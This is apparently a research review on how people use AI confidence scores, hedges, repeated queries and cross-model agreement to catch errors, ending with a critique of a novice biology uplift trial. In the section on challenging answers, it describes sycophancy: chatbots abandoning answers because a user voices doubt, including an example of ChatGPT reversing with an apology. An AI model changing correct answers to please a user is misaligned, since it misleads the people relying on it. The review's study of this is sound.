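Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, found in an early experiment that well-calibrated confidence scores changed when people relied on an AI but not how accurate their decisions were. They asked 72 online workers to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. In each of 40 cases, the workers made their own prediction, then chose whether to use theirs or the AI's. Half of them saw a message with the number of times out of 10 that the AI was right about similar people. The researchers had checked that these numbers matched the AI's actual accuracy.

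Seeing the AI's confidence made workers more selective about when to rely on it. Workers who saw it chose the AI's prediction more often when confidence was above 80%, and seemed to choose it less often when confidence was below 60%. Workers who didn't see it relied on the AI about equally at every level. The researchers detected no difference in accuracy between the two groups' final predictions, but their sample was small.

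The workers were right 65% of the time on their own, and the AI 75%. The cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for the workers, who were less accurate than the AI even when its confidence was low. Replacing its low-confidence answers with their own would therefore have lowered accuracy on average. When the AI's confidence was high, the workers mostly agreed with it already, so trusting it more changed few of their answers.

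Steyvers and colleagues found the same problem with language models. People answering multiple-choice questions followed the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Matching the wording of the model's explanations to its internal confidence helped people recognise doubtful answers but did not improve their own answers; most of them lacked the knowledge to find a better one.

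Participants in an uplift trial can search the internet, which should give them a better fallback than an online worker's general knowledge. But a novice searching for an obscure technical detail may be in much the same position as the people predicting incomes.

People can also fail to use a signal that would have helped them. Cohen and colleagues gave 100 people difficult visual puzzles, again with an AI that was right 60% of the time. Those without the AI got 24.6% right. Those who saw its answers and probabilities got 60.5% right, not significantly more than those who saw only its answers. The researchers then applied a rule to the same responses, taking the AI's answer whenever its top two probabilities were far enough apart and otherwise keeping the participant's. This would have got 69.5% right, mostly because participants had rejected about a quarter of the AI's right answers. They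 constructed the rule afterwards and did not test it on new people, so 69.5% may be too high.

Explanations give people something to check, but researchers disagree about whether they help. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested them on three sets of tasks where the AI was about as accurate as the participants. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. In the LSAT experiment, by contrast, participants given ChatGPT-5's explanations agreed with right answers more often (89.2%) and also corrected wrong ones more often (47.5%). Their accuracy was 72.5%, compared with 60% for the model alone.

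One plausible reason is that readers can follow a written argument and find the faulty step, which would be content checking. Human experts' explanations of the same kind of question, which Cohen and colleagues took from Bansal and colleagues' study, led to only 55.5% accuracy. On the visual puzzles, people who read a language model's explanations corrected 16.2% of its errors, the lowest rate of any group, although the differences between groups were not quite significant.

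### Learning what a signal is worth

Someone who reads "90% confident" for the first time can't know whether the model is usually right when it reports that number. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players as they learned this during tournaments. The players formed nine teams, and each team chose two AI systems as teammates. On some questions, the humans first agreed on an answer, then saw the two AI answers with confidence scores and explanations before giving a final answer.

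The confidence scores were not comparable between systems. In one case, one AI system answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the other answered nitrogen, which was correct, with 87%. The players answered nitrogen, but a team that followed the higher score would have lost the points.

One of the researchers reviewed video recordings and noted the reasons players gave for revising an answer. Players cited confidence scores in 2.2% of revisions, and 52.3% of those revisions were right. They cited their own knowledge in 35.0% of revisions, and 92.4% of those were right. In more than half of all revisions, they followed agreement between the two AI systems. Players may have looked at the scores more often than they mentioned them.

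The teams did learn which AI systems to trust. When the two systems disagreed, teams picked the right answer 27.1% of the time at first and 75.0% of the time later in the tournament. After one system interrupted a question early to answer "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence, when the answer was Christ, its team immediately asked to silence it. This behaviour fits a 2022 experiment by Rechkemmer and Yin, which Poelitz and colleagues cite. In that experiment, an AI's stated confidence influenced what people believed about its answers, but the accuracy they observed had more effect on whether they accepted the answers.

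Feedback can't make up for lacking a good alternative to the AI's answer. Zhang and colleagues gave their workers 20 practice cases and told them after every later case whether they and the AI had been right. That may be why the workers used the confidence numbers sensibly, but it didn't make them more accurate. A novice in an uplift trial could have an even worse alternative, and might not learn whether an answer was right until hours later, if at all.

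### Confidence in oneself

People also reject a model's answer because they are sure of their own. In another experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 27 people answered up to 16 visual puzzles and rated their confidence from 1 to 5 before seeing the AI's answer. Each extra point of confidence multiplied the odds that they would adopt a conflicting AI answer by 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.75). If people with a confidence of 3 switched half the time, those with a confidence of 4 would switch about 37% of the time, and those with a confidence of 5 about 25%.

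This was an exploratory analysis of a small sample, so the exact figure deserves little weight. The participants' confidence was also a poor guide to their ability. They rated their confidence 3.66 out of 5 on average but got 37.0% of the puzzles right on their own. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time, yet they got only 49.8% right after seeing its answers.

Participants' confidence in their own answers makes it hard to tell from a trial's logs whether they used the model's hedges to filter its answers. A participant who drops a hedged answer may have been sure enough of their own to drop the model's even without the hedge. Experts are particularly likely to do this, so a trial could show experts dropping more hedged answers than novices do, even if neither group pays attention to hedges.

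A simple comparison of hedged and unhedged answers can also underestimate the effect of the hedges. This happens if the questions that make a model hedge also make people doubt themselves, because people who doubt themselves are more inclined to accept the model's answer. Researchers can reduce both biases by asking people how sure they are before showing them the model's answer, as Cohen and colleagues did.

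Asking about confidence only at the end of the trial would be too late, because using a model can change it. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked people to plan events such as a camping trip or a staff retreat. In the first study, the 200 participants asked for the AI's advice more often when they had more confidence in AI and less in themselves. In the second, the researchers randomly chose which of the 300 participants received advice, and receiving it raised people's confidence in both the AI and themselves.

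### From single questions to hours of conversation

Most of these experiments present one question, one answer and one sign of confidence at a time, and ask for a decision on each. In an uplift trial, by contrast, a single reply may contain a dozen claims and end with "details may vary", and the reader has to guess which claims the hedge covers. Longer replies may also seem more trustworthy, as Steyvers and colleagues found with short questions, though they say it remains open whether their results apply to longer, open-ended ones.

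In longer tasks, people rarely accept or reject a whole answer. They copy one step, change another and ignore the rest. Colombatto and colleagues therefore measured how similar each participant's plan was to the AI's text. This shows how much of the advice people used, but not why they left parts out.

The planning studies also included omissions, which hedges don't mark. The researchers removed a key step from an AI-written plan for each event and gave everyone the same plan. Participants saw an on-screen warning that AI systems can make mistakes and that they should check important information. Those who chose to use the advice wrote more detailed plans, but they did not check it thoroughly and missed key information. A hedge attached to what the model wrote would not have told them that a step was missing. To notice that, they would have had to know the task or look it up.

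Conversation also gives people more ways to respond when a model hedges. They can ask which part of an answer is uncertain, supply a missing detail, or look something up and return with it. In Poelitz and colleagues' experiment, people could choose to ask for an explanation but never received one, because they were judging recordings. GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 seldom started such an exchange themselves, asking for clarification on 3.5% to 16.7% of instructions when they were given the puzzle as images.

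Short experiments probably make people more attentive to confidence than they would be in a long chat. Zhang and colleagues put a confidence score next to the decision and made workers wait ten seconds before submitting it. Participants in an uplift trial have no such delay and may be skimming after dozens of replies. But a trial participant who notices a hedge has hours to search, read and ask again, while people in most of these experiments had only what they already knew. Short experiments may therefore overstate how often participants in an uplift trial use confidence to discard errors, and understate how much it helps when they do.

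## Asking again and asking a second model: whether disagreement exposes errors and whether people use it

A user can test a confident answer by asking the same question again or by asking a different model. If the two answers conflict, at least one is wrong, so disagreement can expose errors that a model stated without hedging. It doesn't expose errors that both answers repeat, and a user who finds a conflict still has to decide which answer to believe.

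### From five replies to a number

Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers in different chats. Researchers turn this variation into a confidence signal by putting one question to a model several times, each time in a fresh chat, and comparing the replies. Suppose someone asks five times when a certain bridge opened and gets these invented replies:

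| Reply | Meaning |
|---|---|
| "1932." | 1932 |
| "It opened in 1932." | 1932 |
| "The bridge opened to traffic in 1932." | 1932 |
| "1930." | 1930 |
| "I believe it was 1934." | 1934 |

Self-consistency, the simpler of two common methods, takes the most frequent final answer, here 1932. The confidence is the share of replies that give this answer, three out of five, or 60%.

Counting works well for dates and multiple-choice letters, but longer answers can say the same thing in different words. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore measured variation in meaning. A program first groups the replies that mean the same thing, which it tests by checking whether each implies the other. The five replies form three groups, with shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. In the simplest version, semantic entropy is the entropy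 of these shares:

H = −(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2) ≈ 1.37 bits

The entropy would be 0 if all five replies meant the same thing, and log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits, if they all meant different things. A program that compared words instead of meanings would report that maximum here, because no two replies have the same wording. Entropy also depends on how the minority replies divide. If both minority replies had said 1934, self-consistency would still give 60%, but the entropy would fall to 0.97 bits because there would be only one other answer.

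A user should trust an answer less when its semantic entropy is higher. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, reports that semantic entropy detected errors better than token-level confidence measures, and that using it to decide which questions to answer improved accuracy.

An ordinary chat window doesn't show an entropy score, so people have to open new chats, then read and group the replies themselves. Many of the differences they find will not matter. In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT 3.5 twenty questions, twice each. They followed up one reply by rephrasing the question and the other by asking whether the answer was correct. Across the 60 pairs of replies they compared, the most common difference was in wording alone.

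### Errors that come back the same

If the bridge opened in 1934 and the chatbot gives 1932 all five times, self-consistency is 100% and the entropy is 0. Farquhar and colleagues claim to detect only confabulations, their term for wrong answers that are also arbitrary. A model that has picked up a common mistake from its training text will tend to repeat it. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, points out that a model that does badly on a question does not always spread its answers over the options.

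A second model, trained by another company, might not share the mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of hundreds of models on two public leaderboards. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average on Helm (71 models), where random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. On a HuggingFace leaderboard (349 models, mostly ten options per question), the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance.

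Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when their makers and architectures differed. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. Faulty answer keys may explain some of this agreement, especially among accurate models, because two models that both give the correct answer would be marked wrong together.

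Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, and both are wrong on the same 10. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of those 10, as on Helm, a user who compares their answers will see no disagreement on 6 questions that both models got wrong.

| | Answers from the first model | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The second model agrees | 76 | 70 | 6 |
| The second model disagrees | 24 | 10 | 14 |

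Disagreement exposes 14 of the first model's 20 errors, which is far better than the hedges that Sadi and colleagues counted. But the models give the same wrong answer on the other 6, which makes those answers look confirmed. If the models erred independently, both would be wrong on only 4 questions, and with three wrong options to choose from, they would give the same wrong answer on about one of them.

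The user also has to decide what to do about the 24 conflicts. Switching to the second model doesn't help, because each model is right on only 10 of them (42%). As with hedges, the user needs a fallback that is right more often than that.

Polling more models has the same limit. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested a majority vote of 15 models on multiple-choice questions. The vote was right on 84.3% of them, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Shared errors probably don't fully explain why the vote did worse, since it also counted weak and strong models equally. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so a user who could recognise the right answer would do very well, but recognising it takes knowledge or an outside source. With 15 models, some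 of those right answers were also probably lucky guesses.

A second model asked to grade the first can similarly mark errors they share as correct. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking others, this led the grader to overrate models less accurate than itself.

### "Are you sure?"

Many people test an answer by questioning it in the same chat. This differs from asking again in a new chat because the model's input now includes its first answer and the user's doubt. Models often agree with what a user seems to think, which researchers call sycophancy, so a model may change its answer because of the doubt rather than because the answer was wrong.

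Asking a chatbot "are you sure?" helps a user spot errors only if the chatbot abandons a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones. Suppose a chatbot gets 60 of 100 questions right, and when the user challenges every answer, it abandons half of the right ones and half of the wrong ones. Of the 50 abandoned answers, 30 were right. That is the same 60% as in the full set, so an abandoned answer is no more likely to be wrong than any other. A user who accepts every new answer loses 30 right answers and gains at most 20.

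*From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) collected students' conversations with ChatGPT, which include several cases where ChatGPT reversed its answer. In one, it apologised and told a student, "You are correct that the correct answers are b and c." The apology alone doesn't show whether the student had corrected an error or introduced one.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT-4o for factual and mathematical questions. Each person first answered three questions in their own way, without searching the web themselves. Their final answers agreed with ChatGPT's first answer in 33 of 34 cases when it was right and in 9 of 13 when it was wrong.

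Participants then tried the same questions again with follow-up prompts. The researchers suggested several, including asking ChatGPT to explain why it might be wrong and telling it that it was wrong. In 44 of 47 cases, participants gave the same final answer as before. In the other three, they changed a wrong answer to the right one, and in two of those ChatGPT had also switched to the right answer.

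These are changes in people's answers, not ChatGPT's. The researchers noticed that ChatGPT sometimes changed its answer, at random or when participants challenged it, but they did not report how often. Three changes are too few to show whether challenging a model does more good than harm. Participants' confidence changed more often than their answers did, rising in 19 cases and falling in 8. One reason they gave for feeling surer was that ChatGPT had repeated its answer, but a repeated error would reassure them just as much.

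### What readers do with a contradiction

Conflicting answers can make people read more carefully. Lee and colleagues gave 252 people one, two or three AI-written passages about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Some passages correctly named the United Kingdom and others named Germany. Readers then answered three comprehension questions and rated the AI's abilities.

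When the passages conflicted, readers thought less of the AI but scored higher on comprehension. Both effects were stronger with two passages than with three. The researchers estimated that with a more accurate AI, the benefit of two passages would grow and readers' opinion of the AI would fall less. Three passages lowered both comprehension and the ratings. The experiment used only one question and an old model, and a comprehension score doesn't show which answer a reader would have acted on.

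Kim, Vaughan and colleagues measured that more directly in a second study, in which 308 people answered eight questions with two possible answers each. For each question, participants saw a response from a fictional model called Theta, which was right half the time. The researchers varied whether Theta gave an explanation and whether it linked to sources. They chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot test got right, so most participants had little knowledge to rely on.

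| Theta's response | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations increased agreement with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources without an explanation raised agreement with its right answers and lowered agreement with its wrong ones, as would be expected if participants were successfully filtering answers or checking their content. The sources were real and mostly accurate, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened any. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source got 37.0% of the questions right, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open them. Participants chose whether to click, so some of that gap may reflect differences between the people who did and those who didn't.

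Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, along with population figures of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People could notice this contradiction without knowing anything about Brazil. They agreed with the self-contradictory responses 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers with consistent explanations.

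Even that 14-point difference is uncertain evidence of filtering, because the researchers did not add the contradictions at random. They occurred in only three questions, which may have been easier to doubt for other reasons. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so the study can't show whether contradictions would also have led people to reject right answers.

### When several AIs agree

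Agreement between AIs is an attractive signal to someone who has no other way to check an answer. The trivia players in the previous section followed it in more than half of their revisions. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested how 348 online workers in Japan responded to such agreement. Of these, 260 took part in the main comparison of one, three or five AI advisors.

Each worker made 50 predictions of one kind: whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet again. They made a first guess, read the advice and then gave a final answer. The advice came from decision trees, simple programs that sort cases by a series of yes-or-no tests, rather than from chatbots, though GPT-4o wrote the explanations. Every tree was right on 35 of the 50 cases, but they made different mistakes.

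Three advisors helped a little more than one on the income and dating tasks. Accuracy on the income task was 73.7% with three advisors and 70.6% with one, and median accuracy on the dating task was 68% with three and 64% with one. On the reoffending task, the number of advisors made no significant difference. Five advisors were not significantly better than one on any task.

The effect of agreement was much larger. The next table covers cases where a worker's first guess differed from the majority of a three-advisor panel. In a split panel, two advisors agreed and the third did not.

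| Task | Kept a right guess when a unanimous panel was wrong | Kept a right guess when a split panel's majority was wrong | Switched when a unanimous panel was right | Switched when a split panel's majority was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% | 59% | 37% |

On the income task, workers whose first guess was right abandoned it about 79% of the time when all three advisors made the same mistake, but only 40% of the time when one advisor disagreed with the other two. However, a dissenting advisor also made workers less likely to accept the majority's answer when it was correct. With five advisors, one dissenter still made workers follow the majority less often on two of the three tasks. When the five advisors split three to two, workers became less confident on the income and reoffending tasks, and the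 advice did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks.

Following a unanimous panel was often sensible, because the AIs were more accurate when they all agreed. Tsuchiya and Baba describe the result as a mixture of counting votes and conformity, the tendency to go along with a group. The evidence for social pressure is weak. Workers' average ratings of the pressure they felt were all below 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, and these ratings correlated significantly with switching in only one of nine groups. Most workers may simply have treated agreement as evidence. That would not protect them from errors the AIs shared. The trees all learned from the same 500 examples, so they probably shared some errors, as chatbots trained on similar text do.

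Participants in an uplift trial who can use several models could therefore catch more errors on some questions and become more confident in errors on others. Which effect is larger depends on how many errors the models share on that trial's questions, and a leaderboard average for other subjects doesn't measure that.

### How often people question a chatbot

In experiments, researchers show people the conflicting answers, but in ordinary use people have to decide for themselves to question an answer. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examines how often they do, using 489,283 pairs of a chatbot answer and the user's next message from two public collections of conversations, ShareChat and WildChat. In 368,644 of these pairs, the chatbot had made a checkable claim or recommendation and the user's next message engaged with it.

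A language model sorted these replies into three kinds. Checking meant asking for evidence or confirmation, as in "What is your source?" or "Are you sure?" Challenging meant disputing the answer or proposing another one, and accepting meant carrying on without doing either. Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of replies. One person reviewed samples of the labels and agreed with 89% of the checking labels, 92% of the challenging labels and 81% of the accepting labels. Nobody measured how many checks and challenges the labels missed.

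Uncertain wording in an answer was only weakly associated with whether people checked or challenged it. After allowing for topic, length and other features, the ratio of checking to accepting was 1.10 times as high for answers with uncertain wording as for other answers, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 1.04 times as high. The associations were stronger for partial refusals, where the corresponding figures were 1.83 and 2.09. People also checked and challenged answers with web links more. In technical help, uncertain wording was associated with slightly more checking but less challenging.

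These are only associations, since difficult questions may produce both hedged answers and doubtful users. The features of an answer also predicted the user's next move barely better than guessing, with an average AUROC of 0.551. The topic, the type of request and the point in the conversation did somewhat better, at 0.592.

In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users checked or challenged the model's answers in more than 70% of replies. Such conversations were more common in technical help (14.0%) than in writing (5.2%). Users often discover that technical advice is wrong by trying it, so a message such as "that gives an error" would count as a challenge even though the user had already relied on the answer.

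The 28.7% figure doesn't measure how often people dropped an answer. The transcripts don't record clicks on sources or searches in another window. Someone who silently discards an answer and asks a related question can look as if they accepted it, and so can someone who checked it elsewhere and found it right. If an answer made a user give up and close the chat, there is no next message, so the answer isn't in the data. A user can also ask "are you sure?", get a yes, and use the answer. Biswas and Lin also did not assess whether the chatbots' answers were correct, so a challenge in their data could be a person catching an error or talking a chatbot out of a right answer.

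## What the computer-based novice trial recorded

Chat logs rarely show whether an answer was right or what the user did with it. Researchers running a trial can record both, because they have the answer key and collect each participant's final answer. Zhang and co-authors at the data company Scale AI, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and two universities ran such a trial and published it in February 2026. Novices worked on biology problems at a computer, not in a laboratory, and those with language models did far better than those without.

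The researchers also report that most participants with access to models checked the models' output. This is the closest the trial comes to measuring error filtering, but the figure counts anyone who mentioned checking at least once. It doesn't measure how many wrong answers participants discarded, or whether uncertainty expressed in the output influenced those decisions.

### Ten people on six tests

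The 57 participants fell into two groups. Ten people, mostly with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology, spent two months on six tests of multiple-choice and short written questions. They alternated between having the models and having only the internet, so the researchers could compare each person's work under both conditions. The other 47 had science or engineering backgrounds and could program. They did longer coding and design tasks, usually one each, and the researchers randomly assigned each person to one condition.

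Participants had up to 90 minutes per question on most of the tests and up to 13 hours for the longest task. The six tests contained 206 questions, and the same ten people produced the results on six of the eight task sets. A few unusually careful or careless checkers among them could have changed the results noticeably. Some participants had evaluated language models or written prompts before, so they were novices in biology but not in using chatbots. Some comparable trials are smaller. The researchers mention earlier ones with 8 to 10 participants, and a later one in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) had 20, ten for each of the two models it compared.

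People in the model arm could use several models side by side, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. They could compare answers and notice disagreements, which a trial with a single model doesn't allow. These models were among the best of 2025, but newer ones have since overtaken them. People in the internet arm searched the web with AI summaries turned off.

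After statistical adjustment, accuracy was about 5% without the models and over 17% with them. Access to the models multiplied the odds of a correct answer (the ratio of right answers to wrong ones) by 4.16, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87.

The paper's abstract describes this result as "4.16× more accurate", and the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) repeats the claim. But 17% is about three and a half times 5%, so readers who take 4.16 as a ratio of accuracies will overestimate the gain.

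Novices' unadjusted scores on individual tests were mostly higher with the models. On a virology troubleshooting test, novices scored 27.7% with the models and 5.1% without. Experts with only the internet scored 22.2%, though they had 15 to 30 minutes per question while novices had up to 90. The models made a significant difference on every task set except the longest, where novices scored 53.4% with them and 58.2% without. Both arms had received the key scientific paper for that task, which probably left the models less to add.

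### Guesses, notes and logs

Every 30 minutes, participants entered their best guess and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 100. They also kept notes while they worked and wrote at least a paragraph about each task afterwards. The platform logged their queries to the models, except those to Deep Research, a Google tool that writes long reports. Participants submitted those reports themselves.

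The half-hourly guesses show when participants changed their answers, but not why. Suppose a participant enters option B with a confidence of 60 after half an hour, then option D with a confidence of 90 half an hour later. The record doesn't show whether a model's hedge, a second model or a web page prompted the change, or whether B came from a model at all. Scores in the model arm rose over time on most of the tests, so participants with models did revise their answers, on balance for the better. Scores in the internet arm hardly changed.

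Matching the guesses to the logged queries might reveal which of the models' answers people had dropped, but the published analysis of behaviour relies mostly on participants' written reflections. The researchers asked people in the model arm to write about what they had used the models for, which model was good at what, and when a model had been "unhelpful, misleading, or frustrating". The researchers suggested no question about whether a model had seemed unsure, so a participant could have used a model's hedges throughout the trial without thinking to mention them.

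The paper prints eight randomly chosen reflections from the model arm, and none mentions a model expressing doubt. One participant described acting on a different confidence signal, looking for outside information after Claude and Gemini contradicted each other about whether a substance was suitable. Another reported not getting stuck because the models generally gave similar answers. A third described checking the content itself, comparing every number with the original source to be completely sure.

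### What "verification" means in the codebook

The researchers gave a language model a codebook, which defined labels such as "frustration" and "independent research", and had it choose the labels that fitted each written account. The model was not told which arm an account came from, though any mention of asking Claude would have revealed it.

The two labels relevant to filtering were verifying a model's output, which the annotator gave to 83.1% of the model arm, and being unsure which model's answer to trust, which the annotator gave to 51.9%. The researchers cite both figures as evidence that novices did not defer completely to the models.

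The verification label applies when a participant says they cross-checked information from a model before using it. One such statement is enough, so a person who checked one answer in forty counts the same as one who checked all forty. The label also doesn't record why they checked. Someone who looked up a fact because the model hedged would get the same label as someone who looks up every fact.

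The label also doesn't show what the check found. It is the same whether an outside source confirms the model's answer and the person keeps it, or contradicts the answer and the person drops it. The words "before using it" may even exclude people who checked an answer, found it wrong and dropped it. None of the codebook's 21 labels records whether the model hedged, whether the answer was wrong, or whether the participant dropped it.

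The label for doubt comes closer to a confidence signal because it covers people who noticed that models disagreed. But it also covers people who distrusted a single model for any reason, such as the participant in one of the codebook's examples who worries that ChatGPT "might have hallucinated". The 51.9% figure combines both groups and doesn't show what either did next.

It is also unclear what the percentages are based on. The researchers describe them as shares of 57 participants, but no whole number of people out of 57 or fewer gives 83.1%. All the percentages for the model arm fit a total of 77 (64 of 77 is 83.1%, and 40 of 77 is 51.9%), and those for the internet arm fit 68, though these totals are inferred from rounded figures. The 77 units might be pairings of a person with a task set, since the ten people who took the six tests would then appear several times. If so, one habitual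 checker could account for several of the 64.

The annotations also record a refusal by a language model for 22.1% of the internet arm, which had no language models. The codebook doesn't define this label, so it may come from an automatic phrase search rather than the annotator's judgement. The oddity is still a reason to treat the other percentages as approximate.

### Sure of their own answers

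The trial also recorded participants' confidence ratings, which might seem to measure filtering more directly. People in both arms were overconfident, but those with models were less so. When participants rated their confidence at 100, those with models were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% in the internet arm. The researchers conclude that models improve how well people's confidence matches their accuracy.

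These ratings concern the participants' own answers, and they could improve even if no participant noticed how confident the models were. If a participant copied every answer from a model that is right 45% of the time and always entered a confidence of 100, they would be right 45% of the time at full confidence, as the model arm was, while ignoring every hedge. Another participant could reach the same figure with a less accurate model by dropping its doubtful answers. The ratings don't include the model's confidence, so they can't distinguish between these two participants.

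Participants in the model arm were better calibrated, but they may still have made more confident mistakes, because they gave ratings of 90 to 100 much more often than those in the internet arm. In an invented example where participants were certain of 60 answers out of 100 in the model arm and 20 out of 100 in the internet arm, these accuracy rates would leave 33 confident errors in the model arm and 13 in the internet arm. A planner worried about people acting on wrong answers would therefore want to know how often they felt certain as well as how often they were right when they did.

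### Corrections that don't add up

A third result seems to show participants catching errors. The researchers estimate that access to models raised the share of responses with "major error correction" by 37.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5.6 to 66.5). They suggest that models may help more through error correction than through explanations or information gathering.

The codebook applies this label when a participant finds and fixes a mistake that would have changed the outcome. Its examples are of participants correcting their own work, such as switching materials after choosing the wrong one. The label would cover both a novice who fixed their own error after a model pointed it out and a novice who caught a model's error. Only the second case could be filtering, and even then the novice might have relied on a textbook rather than on the model's low confidence. Only 12% of participants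 chose error detection as the most useful kind of help they had received from a model.

The size of the increase is also hard to reconcile with another figure in the paper. Only 16.9% of participants in the model arm ever received the label, but an increase of 37 points means that at least 37% of the arm's responses had it. Both can be true only if that 16.9% wrote more than a third of all the responses and corrected a major error in nearly every one, or if the statistical adjustment changed the figures a lot. The gratitude label has the same problem, with an estimated rise of 45 points although only 10.4% of the model arm ever received it.

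For some labels, the two sets of figures point in opposite directions. The adjusted estimate is that models raised the share of responses labelled as overwhelmed by 39.5 percentage points. But 10.4% of participants in the model arm ever received that label, compared with 20.6% in the internet arm. The researchers warn against using the second set of figures to compare the arms, because it only describes the data. The warning is reasonable, but it doesn't explain how such large increases could come from so few people.

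The data behind the adjusted estimates may be part of the answer. The researchers kept only questions that at least five people answered, and only task sets with at least eight such questions. Most of the tests had two participants per question, or four if that means two in each arm, and the coding sets had too few tasks. If "question" means a test question, almost no data would have met these criteria. It may instead mean a question on the reflection form, but the paper doesn't make this clear. Until that is settled, the 37-point increase is weak evidence that participants corrected more errors and no evidence about hedges.

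### When the models did better alone

The researchers also gave the tests directly to the models. The best standalone model usually outscored the novices who had models to help them.

| Test | Novices with models | Standalone models |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% (best model) |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 60.5% (best model) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% (average) |
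| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 21.1% (best model), 10.7% (average) |

On the molecular biology test, the best model scored almost twice as high as the novices. But the novices couldn't have known which model was best, and the researchers could identify it only after marking the answers. Participants sent a third of their messages to Gemini 2.5 Pro and the rest to a range of other models. A novice who copied all their answers from a weaker model would score below the best one without having rejected any right answers. On the pathogen test, there was no gap between the novices' score and the average model's.

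The scoring could also magnify small losses. Each question on the molecular biology test had several statements, and participants had to select all the correct ones and no others. If a question has six statements and a model judges each correctly 89% of the time, independently, it gets the whole question right about 50% of the time (0.89^6). A novice who judges each statement correctly 80% of the time gets the whole question right only 26% of the time. These rates are invented, but they produce results close to the real scores, so novices might have lost half their marks by making only about one more error per eleven statements than the model would have made alone. The researchers also calculated a score that gives credit for partly correct answers. Comparing novices with standalone models on that score would show how much of the gap comes from the all-or-nothing marking.

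Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many subjects, is the clearest exception. The researchers suggest that going back and forth with a model is especially useful on open-ended tasks like these. But the trial used only 18 of the exam's questions, and a score of 27.8% corresponds to 5 right answers. With so few questions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 50%. The researchers also stopped using this test early because some participants had found the full questions online. The result is weak evidence that people improve on what models can do alone.

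On the longest task, novices with models also beat the average standalone model, but two of the four models refused most or all of that task's prompts, and the researchers scored refusals as zero. They also accidentally left part of the instructions out of the human version and marked people on fewer criteria. Both exceptions are therefore little evidence of whether novices caught the models' errors.

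### Several ways to lose a right answer

Where novices fell short of the models, filtering is one possible cause, since they may have replaced doubtful but correct answers with worse ones. They might also have asked a poor question and so never seen the right answer. In one printed reflection, a participant asked a model to describe a procedure and then compared the description with the answer choices, instead of giving the model the choices. Another noticed that the model's answer changed depending on whether the prompt included the choices. The annotator recorded direct requests for an answer in 80.5% of the model arm, but again this means at least once, so it doesn't rule out poor questions elsewhere.

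A third possibility is that participants made errors when copying answers from the model's reply. Someone who reads a long reply and ticks four of the five statements it supports gets no credit, even if they trusted the reply completely. The codebook has a label for summaries that leave out important details, and the annotator applied it to only 2.6% of the model arm. But a participant who overlooks a statement is unlikely to write about overlooking it, so this figure probably misses most copying errors.

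Bean and colleagues could separate some of these causes in their medical trial because they searched the conversations for the conditions each model had mentioned. In a sample they read closely, the user supplied more symptoms later in 7 of the 16 conversations with incomplete opening messages. Zhang's published analysis has no such breakdown, so it doesn't show how much of the loss came from rejected answers.

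The researchers favour underreliance as a partial explanation, which implies that novices would have scored higher if they had deferred to the model more. This fits the accuracy figures, since a novice who scores 5% without help will rarely have a better answer than a model that scores several times as high.

The behavioural data don't establish underreliance. The researchers say that participants who deferred more did better, but the codebook has no label for deference, and the tables of coded behaviour compare the two arms without relating participants' behaviour to their scores. The researchers also describe participants as generally very deferential. That could be compatible with underreliance if the few answers participants rejected were mostly right, but showing this would require counting the rejected answers and checking whether they were correct.

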